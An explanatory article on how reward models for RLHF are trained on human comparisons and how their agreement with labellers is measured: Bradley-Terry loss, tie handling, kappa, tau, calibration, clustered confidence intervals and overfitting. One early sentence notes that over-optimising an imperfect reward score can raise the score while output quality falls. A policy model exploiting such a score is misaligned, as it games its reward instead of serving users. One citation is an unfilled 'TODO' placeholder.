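# How Well Learned Reward Models Agree with Human Labellers, and What Their Training and Validation Accuracy Show

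## What is a reward model, and how is it trained on human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one possible output and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, called a labeller, looks at two outputs for the same prompt and records which is better. Training adjusts the network so that the outputs people prefer score higher. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first version of ChatGPT. A reward model can score the preferred output higher in nearly all of its training comparisons but in only 60 to 80 percent of new ones.

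Reward models are trained on human comparisons because people can judge outputs more easily than they can specify what makes one good. For example, nobody can write down a rule that separates good summaries from bad ones, but most people who read two summaries can pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that comparing two answers also usually takes less effort than writing an ideal one as a demonstration. A reward model trained on a limited number of these comparisons can then score outputs that no labeller has read.

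A reward model's scores have two main uses. One is to train a policy, the model that produces the outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) established this approach for language models at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to shift a summarising model towards summaries with higher scores. They also penalised the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because optimising an imperfect score too strongly can raise the score while the quality of the outputs falls. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The other use is best-of-N sampling,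 in which the policy writes N outputs and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, with no further training needed.

As of 2026, developers use reward models alongside automatic checks. A program can verify a mathematical answer or run code against tests, while reward models score qualities no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful or well written. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two open models, describes a training stage that mixes both kinds of task, with each sample scored by either an automatic check or a reward model.

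### One comparison, step by step

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

The prompt, the two outputs and the label make up a complete preference pair. The label doesn't record why the person preferred one output. They may have cared about the right name, the caveat, the fuller sentence or all of these, so the reward model has to learn from many such pairs which features are associated with being preferred.

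Training starts by scoring both answers. The network reads the prompt with the first answer and returns a number, then does the same with the second. The network is normally a pretrained language model whose layer for predicting the next word has been replaced with a small "head", which turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. Lambert (2026) describes this as the default design in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a model like LLaMA 7B, the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Stiennon and colleagues gave the head random weights at the start, so the first scores meant very little.

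Suppose that, some way into training, the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2 (the numbers are invented for illustration). Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred output, y⁻ for the other and r for the score. The margin is the difference:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1

The Bradley-Terry model turns the margin into a probability that a person prefers y⁺:

P(y⁺ preferred) = e^r(x, y⁺) / (e^r(x, y⁺) + e^r(x, y⁻)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

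The last expression is the logistic function, often written σ(m). It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A margin of 1 gives 0.731, so the network assigns a 73 percent probability to the choice the person made.

The log loss measures how badly that prediction did. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

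In the example, the loss is 0.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)), so widening the margin reduces the loss at a rate equal to the probability the network gave to the wrong answer, here 0.269. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's. In practice, it averages the loss over a small batch of pairs before each update, and it usually updates the whole network as well as the head.

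| Margin | Probability given to the recorded label | Log loss | Pressure to widen the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A network that gave every output the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so 0.693 is the baseline for a network that has learned nothing about which outputs people prefer. The loss is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The loss for the pair at −5 is more than 700 times the loss for the pair at 5, and about seven times the loss for a pair with equal scores. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins on pairs the network already orders correctly, though the effect weakens as the margins grow.

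### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and its classic use is ranking players or teams from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked what one has to believe about labellers for the same formula to fit them. Their answer has three parts. Every output has a fixed true value for its prompt. Each labeller perceives that value shifted by a personal bias, and picks whichever output then looks better. And the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. (With a normal distribution one gets a close relative, Thurstone's model of 1927.)

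On this reading, the 0.731 above means that about 73 of 100 randomly drawn labellers would choose the Ramaphosa answer. The dataset usually records only one labeller's choice for each comparison.

Reward modelling differs from sport in having far less data on each competitor. Sun and colleagues compare it with a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. One such arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average, enough to estimate its strength from its own results. In reward modelling, labellers typically compare each output with only one other, once. N outputs therefore give about N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate strength for each.

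The method works because the network predicts each output's score from its text instead of estimating a separate strength for each output, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its line-up before it has played. If only the head is trained, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. Because the network works from the text, it can score outputs that nobody has compared, which is its purpose. We cannot tell from the training pairs whether those scores are any good.

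Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry formula is unnecessary. They say a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and an ordinary classifier trained to tell preferred outputs from rejected ones can do that too. This seems clearly right for best-of-N sampling, where only the top-ranked output matters. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to raise its average score, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order.

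### Why only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example makes them 11.2 and 10.2 but leaves the margin at 1, the probability at 0.731 and the loss at 0.313. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ between prompts because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine the constant for any prompt.

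Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between outputs to the same prompt, so a single score has no meaning on its own. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a medical question scores 1, the poem is not necessarily better as a poem than the answer is as an answer. The scores for each prompt include some offset that the training data never corrected. Comparisons between outputs to different prompts would put the scores on a common scale, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting them.

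The free constant does little harm to the policy because it raises or lowers the scores of all outputs for a prompt by the same amount, so the best output still scores highest. Developers tend to fix the overall level for convenience. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with labeller-written answers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. A single shift for the whole model doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

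Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probabilities. Doubling every score turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2 and raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881. The outputs stay in the same order, but the model now predicts that more people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

### From rankings to pairs

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine outputs per prompt, rather than two, and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each output can be paired with K − 1 others, and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice. If a labeller ranks four outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst, the ranking gives six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36.

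The pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. They all come from one person looking at one prompt, and a ranking can't contain the contradictions that separate choices can, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. At 6 to 36 pairs each, the roughly 33,000 training prompts in the InstructGPT reward data would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The number of prompts is a better guide than the number of pairs to how much information the labellers provided.

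Ouyang and colleagues found that they had to respect this in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one big dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss for one prompt = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × the sum of −log σ(m) over its pairs

Each prompt then counts once, however many outputs the labeller ranked. Training also takes less compute, because the network processes each output once instead of once for every pair it appears in.

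### Training, validation and test data

Before training, developers divide the comparisons into three sets. They use the training set to update the network's weights. They keep the validation set out of these updates and use it to decide when to stop training, which learning rate to use, and which version to keep. They also keep the test set out of the updates, and ideally don't use it until every decision has been made, because a set used to make enough choices is no longer a fair sample of new data. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch, to avoid overfitting.

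The way comparisons are split between the training and validation sets can inflate validation accuracy. Suppose A, B and C are responses to the same prompt. If the training set contains A over B and B over C, and the validation set contains A over C, the network can get the third pair right from the scores it learned on the first two, and the validation result will look better than it should. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in the same set prevents this. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5 percent of their 123,169 Reddit posts for validation. Ouyang and colleagues were stricter and split their prompts by user, so that nobody with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets.

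Training accuracy is the share of training pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Validation accuracy is the same share on the validation pairs. Each pair has two outputs, so random scores would be right 50 percent of the time. A validation accuracy of 75 percent is therefore halfway between chance and full agreement with the labels.

The same measure can be used for some newer "generative" reward models, which write out an assessment before they judge. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reason at length, then must choose one of two responses, with no ties. Both methods end in a choice between two responses, so one can count how often that choice matches the label.

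*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies to support the claim that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones, while Lambert writes that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. The results in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) are consistent with both claims. Its 32-billion-parameter generative model scored 91.2 percent on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, against 94.3 for Skywork-Reward, a conventional scoring model. On PandaLM Test, a set labelled by people, it scored 78.8 percent against Skywork-Reward's 76.6.

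## How is agreement between a reward model and human labellers measured?

The usual measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy, and training accuracy and validation accuracy are both forms of it. The result depends heavily on whose labels are used and which pairs are excluded.

### Whose label counts

Suppose 70 percent of labellers would prefer output A to output B, and the reward model scores A higher. If the dataset records one labeller's choice, the model has a 70 percent chance of matching it. If the dataset records the majority choice of three labellers, the chance rises to 78 percent, and with a very large panel it approaches 100 percent. The model is the same in all three cases, so accuracy against single labels isn't comparable to accuracy against majority labels.

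Measured agreement also depends on who the labellers are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the choices made on about 320 pairs by the crowdworkers who had labelled the data, by researchers at Anthropic, and by reward models trained on the crowdworkers' labels. The reward models agreed most with the crowdworkers, but the largest one also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did (about 63 percent). These pairs may have been a poor sample, since reward model accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set.

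Some benchmarks don't use labellers' choices. To build *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses in different styles and then write a prompt to suit each one. The response each prompt was written for counts as the preferred one. People inspected a fifth of the items, but a score on this benchmark mostly measures agreement with its design.

### What happens to ties

Labellers often can't choose between two outputs. According to *TODO* (2024), 29.4 percent of the pairs are ties in one public dataset of votes from the website Chatbot Arena. A reward model almost never gives two outputs the same score, so its scores alone will almost never match a labeller's tie.

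A reward model's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats ties. If labellers call 300 of 1,000 pairs ties and the model is right on 525 of the other 700, its accuracy is 75 percent when ties are dropped, 67.5 percent when each tie earns half a point, and 52.5 percent when every tie counts as an error. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that VideoReward, a reward model for generated video, scores 73.66 percent without ties and 59.69 percent with them on the same benchmark.

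Dropping ties also tends to leave the easier pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties concentrate in comparisons between language models that voters rate about equally. Bai and colleagues went further and dropped every pair on which the labeller had expressed only the weakest available preference, so their accuracies cover only pairs on which the labeller had a fairly clear preference. Dropping ties is defensible because a tie has no right answer to predict, but it makes accuracy higher than it would be on all the pairs the labellers saw.

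The reward model can produce ties too, especially if it rates outputs on a short scale. Zhou and Li's formula counts equal scores as errors. That probably explains why a Qwen2.5-7B model that rated each response separately in their tests got 43.77 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. On *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, VisionReward expressed no preference on 21 percent of pairs. It ranked seventh of nine models when those pairs counted as wrong and second when they didn't count.

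A third option is to make the tie a prediction in its own right. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on automatic evaluation metrics, treats each pair as a three-way choice and gives credit for a correctly predicted tie. A reward model needs some rule for declaring ties before anyone can score it this way. One such rule adds a parameter θ, greater than 1, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y⁺ preferred) = e^r(x, y⁺) / (e^r(x, y⁺) + θ e^r(x, y⁻))

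The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both outputs' probabilities of winning. With θ = 2 and equal scores, each output has a one-third chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is also one third. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) used this version because the plain Bradley-Terry model often gave tied pairs sizeable score differences. *WebGPT* (2021) used a simpler method, keeping ties in training with a label of 50 percent, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

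Labellers can also grade their preferences, from "significantly better" to "roughly equal". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict these grades, and about 85 percent of the models' predictions on held-out data were within one level of the label. That figure isn't comparable with a pairwise accuracy of 85 percent, because it counts predictions one level off as correct.

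### Correcting for chance

Two people flipping coins agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reward model and the human labellers would match if each picked each option at its usual rate but chose independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

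When ties are dropped and the two outputs are in random order, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. Kappa then adds no information beyond accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 75 percent always gives a kappa of 0.50. Kappa is more useful when some answers are much more common than others. If labellers mark 90 percent of outputs as safe, a model that marks every output as safe has an accuracy of 90 percent and a kappa of 0.

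In the example with 300 ties, the labellers choose each side 35 percent of the time and the model chooses each side 50 percent of the time. Chance agreement is then 35 percent, and a raw agreement of 52.5 percent gives a kappa of 0.27. The same model and labels give a kappa of 0.50 when ties are excluded, so kappa still depends on how ties are treated. Kappa also gives a disagreement over two nearly equal answers the same weight as one over a good answer and a terrible one.

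### Rankings and the top choice

When labellers rank several outputs, one can compare whole rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. With n outputs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

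Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model gives its highest score to the output that people like best.

Suppose a labeller ranks four outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst. If the reward model gives the same ranking but swaps two adjacent outputs, it gets 5 of the 6 pairs right, and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The top choice changes only if the swapped outputs are A and B.

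| Reward model's order | Pairs right | Tau | Rho | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | A, the best |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | B, the second best |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.20 | A, the best |
| D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | 0.00 | −0.20 | D, the worst |

Without ties, tau is again twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so on a single ranking it carries the same information as accuracy. A variant called tau-b allows for ties. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used it to compare reward functions with human preferences:

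τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Kendall's tau-b is (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, X is the number that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. For the example with 300 ties, tau-b is (525 − 175)/√(700 × 1,000), or 0.42.

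Rho penalises large differences in rank more than tau does, so the last two rows of the table differ. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports rho for robot reward models on 1,000 test items with human ratings. The best model reached 0.42 when it scored items singly and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. For a Bradley-Terry model, pooling outputs from many prompts into one rho would be a mistake, because each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary offset. Computing rho within each prompt and then averaging is safer.

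Tau and rho give no extra weight to the top of the ranking, though only the top matters in best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N accuracy ignores everything below first place, so the second and fourth rows of the table both count as failures, although the reward model picks a good output in one and the worst output in the other. Best-of-N accuracy also falls as N grows, so it means little unless N is stated.

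On *RMGAP*, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 69.97 percent of pairs right but picked the right response out of four only 49.16 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. If its three comparisons per prompt were independent, it would pick the right response about 34 percent of the time (0.70³). It does better because all three comparisons involve the same preferred response, and a response that scores above one alternative tends to score above the others. The gap between two models can also depend on the measure. Two ways of using Qwen2.5-7B as a judge differed by 3.1 points on pairs (61.30 and 58.23 percent) but by only 0.3 points on best-of-four (37.16 and 36.84 percent).

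### Calibration

All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration also depends on the size of the score differences. It measures how closely the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from those differences match labellers' choices. For example, if a reward model is well calibrated, labellers should prefer the higher-scoring output in about 95 percent of pairs whose scores differ by 3.

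In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's reward models by plotting accuracy against score difference and comparing the result with the logistic curve. They held out 35 percent of the data for the test, instead of their usual 5 percent, to get more precise estimates. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their score differences implied.

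Reward models with the same accuracy can differ in calibration. For example, two models may both be right on 70 percent of pairs, while one always gives its choice a probability of 70 percent and the other always gives 99 percent. The first has a log loss of 0.61 and the second 1.39, twice the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair 50 percent. The second model would badly mislead anyone who used its score differences to estimate how many people would notice an improvement. Calibration isn't enough on its own either, since the model that gives every pair 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better.

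Good calibration let Bai and colleagues read a gain in reward during reinforcement learning as a predicted rate of human preference, as long as the people whose preferences were being predicted resembled the labellers and the scores stayed within the range they had tested. They found significant failures when training pushed scores much higher.

More recent work usually reduces calibration to one number, the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it for preference pairs by sorting predictions into bins by predicted probability, then averaging the gap between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighted by bin size. If 600 pairs have a predicted probability of 60 percent and an observed frequency of 65 percent, and 400 pairs have 90 and 80 percent, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 10 points on RewardBench for models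 built on Qwen3 at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident on the few others.

More accurate reward models also tend to be better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for the reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. They found that a model's calibration rank correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with its benchmark rank. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in mathematics a small error can make an answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a less reliable sign of whether it is right.

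Poor calibration is also much easier to fix than poor accuracy. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting two numbers, a and b, on half of a test set, so that the confidence becomes σ(a × margin + b). On the other half, the calibration error was under 3 points. This rescaling doesn't change the scores, so every pair stays in the same order and the accuracy stays the same.

Calibration results on RewardBench and similar sets need careful interpretation because the labels mostly mark one response as correct, so a well-calibrated model's probabilities predict how often it will be right. Bai and colleagues compared their models with the choices of individual labellers, which is closer to predicting how many people would prefer an output.

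### How precise is an accuracy figure?

An accuracy measured on a limited number of pairs is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting its standard error, which for n independent pairs and an accuracy of p is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured agreement rate. For 70 percent agreement on 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points, so the interval runs from 67.2 to 72.8 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs.

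Many published figures are based on far fewer pairs. *DualEval* (2026) reports that one reward model matched the human choice on 87.5 percent of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9 percent of 195 coding pairs. The formula gives each figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points.

The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same prompt are not. In the last row of the table of rankings, the reward model overrated one output, D, and so got three pairs wrong. In a ranking of nine outputs, the same mistake would make eight pairs wrong. Pairs from one ranking also share a labeller, and Ouyang and colleagues described them as very correlated.

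A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish, gives the size of this effect. If each prompt supplies k pairs, and c is the correlation between the results on two pairs from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + c(k − 1). If c were 0.3 (an invented figure), then for 1,000 pairs from rankings of four outputs, k would be 6, the factor would be 2.5, and the interval would widen from 2.8 to 4.5 points. With rankings of nine outputs, k would be 36 and the interval would be 9.6 points, about what 87 independent pairs would give.

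In practice there is no need to guess c, because one can compute the interval by prompt:

1. Give each pair 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the overall accuracy.
2. Add up the results within each prompt.
3. Square each prompt's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of pairs. This is the clustered standard error.

The standard error grows when a prompt's pairs tend to be right or wrong together, because the prompt's total is then far from zero. If the pairs are unrelated, pluses and minuses cancel and the result is close to that of the simple formula. Miller used this method on ordinary language-model tests and found that the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the simple one on one reading test and more than 3 times on another, where many questions shared a passage.

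The bootstrap gives a similar answer by resampling. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each prompt drawn, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this method. Neither method is reliable with only a few prompts. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for small samples.

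Confidence intervals clustered by prompt may still understate the uncertainty, because they account for the limited set of prompts but not the limited set of labellers. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80 percent of Bai and colleagues' data, so their test pairs share labellers as well as conversations.

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is easier than measuring either one alone, because both tend to fail on the same hard pairs. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference pair by pair. Suppose two models score 70 and 72 percent on 1,000 independent pairs. Treating their results as unrelated gives an interval of plus or minus 4.0 points on the difference. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the paired calculation narrows this to plus or minus 2.8 points, which is still too wide to show that the second model is better.

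### Twelve metrics on one benchmark

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, computed twelve metrics for each reward model in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to find out which metric best predicts the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor.

Seven of the metrics use 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes comparing answers from 20 language models. The other five use questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. For each of 2,555 prompts, a language model wrote 32 responses, and an automatic check marked each one correct or incorrect.

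| Labels | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Accuracy | Share of votes matched, ties excluded |
| Human votes | Spearman's rho | Match between two rankings of the 20 language models |
| Human votes | Kendall's tau | The same, counted by pairs of language models |
| Human votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Match between each language model's win rates against the others |
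| Human votes | Separability | How many pairs of language models the reward model tells apart with confidence |
| Human votes | Confidence agreement | Whether those confident orderings match the voters' |
| Human votes | Brier score | Squared error of the predicted probabilities |
| Correctness | Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the correct response wins |
| Correctness | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses |
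| Correctness | Maximum score | Best result from picking the top of K responses, for any K up to 32 |
| Correctness | End score | The same at K = 32 |
| Correctness | Error | Squared gap between the pick and the best response available |

The tau and rho here measure agreement on the ranking of language models rather than of individual outputs. The reward model Athene-RM-70B matched only 66.6 percent of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a rho of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. Each language model appears in about 1,600 votes, so errors on single pairs mostly cancel out.

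Errors cancel out only if they don't favour particular language models. Frick and colleagues also tested language models prompted to act as judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different prompts, matched almost the same share of votes, 65.7 and 65.3 percent, but their rankings of the 20 models had rhos of 0.97 and 0.85. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors probably favoured some language models' answers over others', which pairwise accuracy doesn't show.

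## Why does training accuracy keep rising after validation accuracy has stopped?

During the first pass through the data, a reward model mostly learns patterns that also hold for new comparisons, so training and validation accuracy both rise. On later passes it increasingly learns details of particular training pairs, which raises training accuracy but does little to raise validation accuracy. Minimising the log loss encourages this because the loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident in the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

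### The usual curves

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, plotted training and validation accuracy for a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used Anthropic's public dialogue data, about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept a tenth of it for validation. Each update used 32 pairs, so an epoch takes about 4,800 updates.

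Training and validation performance rose almost together in the first epoch. After that, training performance kept improving, while validation performance stopped improving and slipped slightly. In a comparison of several training methods, the standard one peaked on the validation set at around 4,500 updates, close to the end of the first epoch. For comparison, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports 68 percent accuracy on held-out harmlessness comparisons from the same Anthropic data.

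Wang and colleagues also found that the scores of preferred and rejected outputs both rose, with jumps at around 5,000 and 10,000 updates, where one epoch ends and the next begins. The average gap between the two barely changed. Both scores can rise by the same amount without affecting the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

Meanwhile, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 on both training and validation pairs. By about 10,000 updates, they were close to 0 or 1 for most validation pairs, and some of these predictions were wrong. Such extreme probabilities require large gaps between the two scores, yet the average gap on validation pairs stayed steady, probably because large negative gaps where the model was wrong offset much of the growth in the positive ones.

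### Why the curves match during the first epoch

Developers usually record training accuracy during training, by counting how many pairs in each batch the network orders correctly before the optimiser adjusts the weights on that batch. In the first epoch, every batch is new to the network when it is scored, so training accuracy is a kind of validation accuracy, and the two curves should agree apart from sampling noise.

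The second epoch repeats pairs that the network has already been trained to fit. Training accuracy tends to jump when this epoch starts, because some of what the network learned about each pair was specific to that pair. Re-scoring the whole training set at the end of the first epoch would show the same gap between training and validation accuracy earlier. A developer who looks only at the accuracy recorded during training could wrongly conclude that a single epoch causes no overfitting.

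The match also depends on the pairs containing new text. This explains why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted within a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from their rankings. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the epoch, so the network can be updated on the same text eight separate times in one pass. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by processing each prompt's pairs together, so that each output contributed to only one update. This considerably improved validation accuracy and validation loss.

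### Why the training loss never reaches a minimum

The 7-billion-parameter model had about 46,000 weights for every training label. A network that large can learn to rank nearly every training pair as labelled, whether or not the label reflects a general pattern.

If a reward model scores the preferred response higher in every training pair, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair, however large the scores already are. No finite set of scores therefore minimises the loss, and the optimiser can always reduce it by making the network more confident.

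Repeated labels would prevent this. If ten people had compared the same two outputs and seven had preferred A, the loss for that pair would be smallest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Any wider margin would raise the loss on the three dissenting labels by more than it lowered the loss on the other seven. But most datasets record only one label per pair, so nothing in the training data shows that three people in ten would have disagreed.

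Until the network has fitted every training pair, the pairs it still gets wrong have a disproportionate influence. Suppose it orders 95 of 100 pairs correctly, each with a margin of 5, and the other 5 wrongly, each with a margin of −1. The pressure to widen the margin is 0.007 on each correct pair and 0.731 on each wrong one, so the five wrong pairs supply about 85 percent of the total pressure.

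If those five pairs have mistaken labels or are unusual in some other way, general patterns won't help the network fit them. It has to rely on details peculiar to each pair, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase. Training accuracy then rises from 95 to 100 percent. New pairs rarely contain the same details, and when they do, the details are about as likely to mislead the network as to help it. Validation accuracy tends to level off rather than collapse because the general patterns from the first epoch are still there. (Disagreement among labellers also limits how high it could have gone.)

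Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence for this account. They sorted the training pairs by how strongly a vote of ten reward models supported the recorded label, then trained new models on subsets of different sizes, starting from the best-supported pairs. When a subset left out the labels that the vote contradicted, validation accuracy did not fall with further training. This suggests that the contradicted labels cause much of the decline in validation accuracy.

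Mislabelled pairs don't explain why the probabilities crowd towards 0 and 1. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels on the most doubtful tenth of the pairs, the probabilities reached these extremes sooner, at around 5,000 updates rather than 10,000. We would expect this from the shape of the loss, because consistent labels are easier to fit and so the network starts simply widening its margins earlier.

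### A single wrong label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much damage one label can do, using an example with three options whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller has a 0.73 probability of preferring option 1 in either comparison.

For options 1 and 2, the labels will split roughly 731 to 269. The loss is then smallest at a margin of log(731/269) = 1.00, which is the true difference.

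For options 1 and 3 there is only one label, and with probability 0.27 it favours option 3. In that case the loss for the pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(r₁ − r₃))

where r₁ and r₃ are the two scores. It falls whenever r₃ rises relative to r₁, and it never stops falling. With enough training, the fitted difference r₁ − r₃ goes to minus infinity, and option 3, which is no better than option 2, ends up with the highest score of the three.

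If the single label favours option 1, the difference goes to plus infinity. The order is now right, but the model predicts that everyone will prefer option 1, when 27 percent of people wouldn't. Both outcomes are costly on new comparisons of the two options:

| Fitted margin of option 1 over option 3 | Accuracy on new comparisons | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true difference) | 73% | 0.58 |
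| 5 | 73% | 1.35 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.04 |
| −5 | 27% | 3.66 |

Zhu and colleagues turned the example into a theorem. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which fitting the data completely has at least a 9 percent chance of making the loss on new data arbitrarily large. A rough calculation shows where the 9 percent comes from. If one pair makes up 1/n of all comparisons, it appears exactly once in n draws about 37 percent of the time. Its single label then favours the worse option 27 percent of the time, so the chance of both is about 10 percent. With more options there are more such pairs, and the chance that this happens to at least one of them approaches certainty.

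It is a standard result that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows without limit, if the share of comparisons going to each pair stays fixed. Overfitting comes from pairs with too few comparisons. In reward modelling, almost all pairs have too few, since labellers typically compare each output with only one other.

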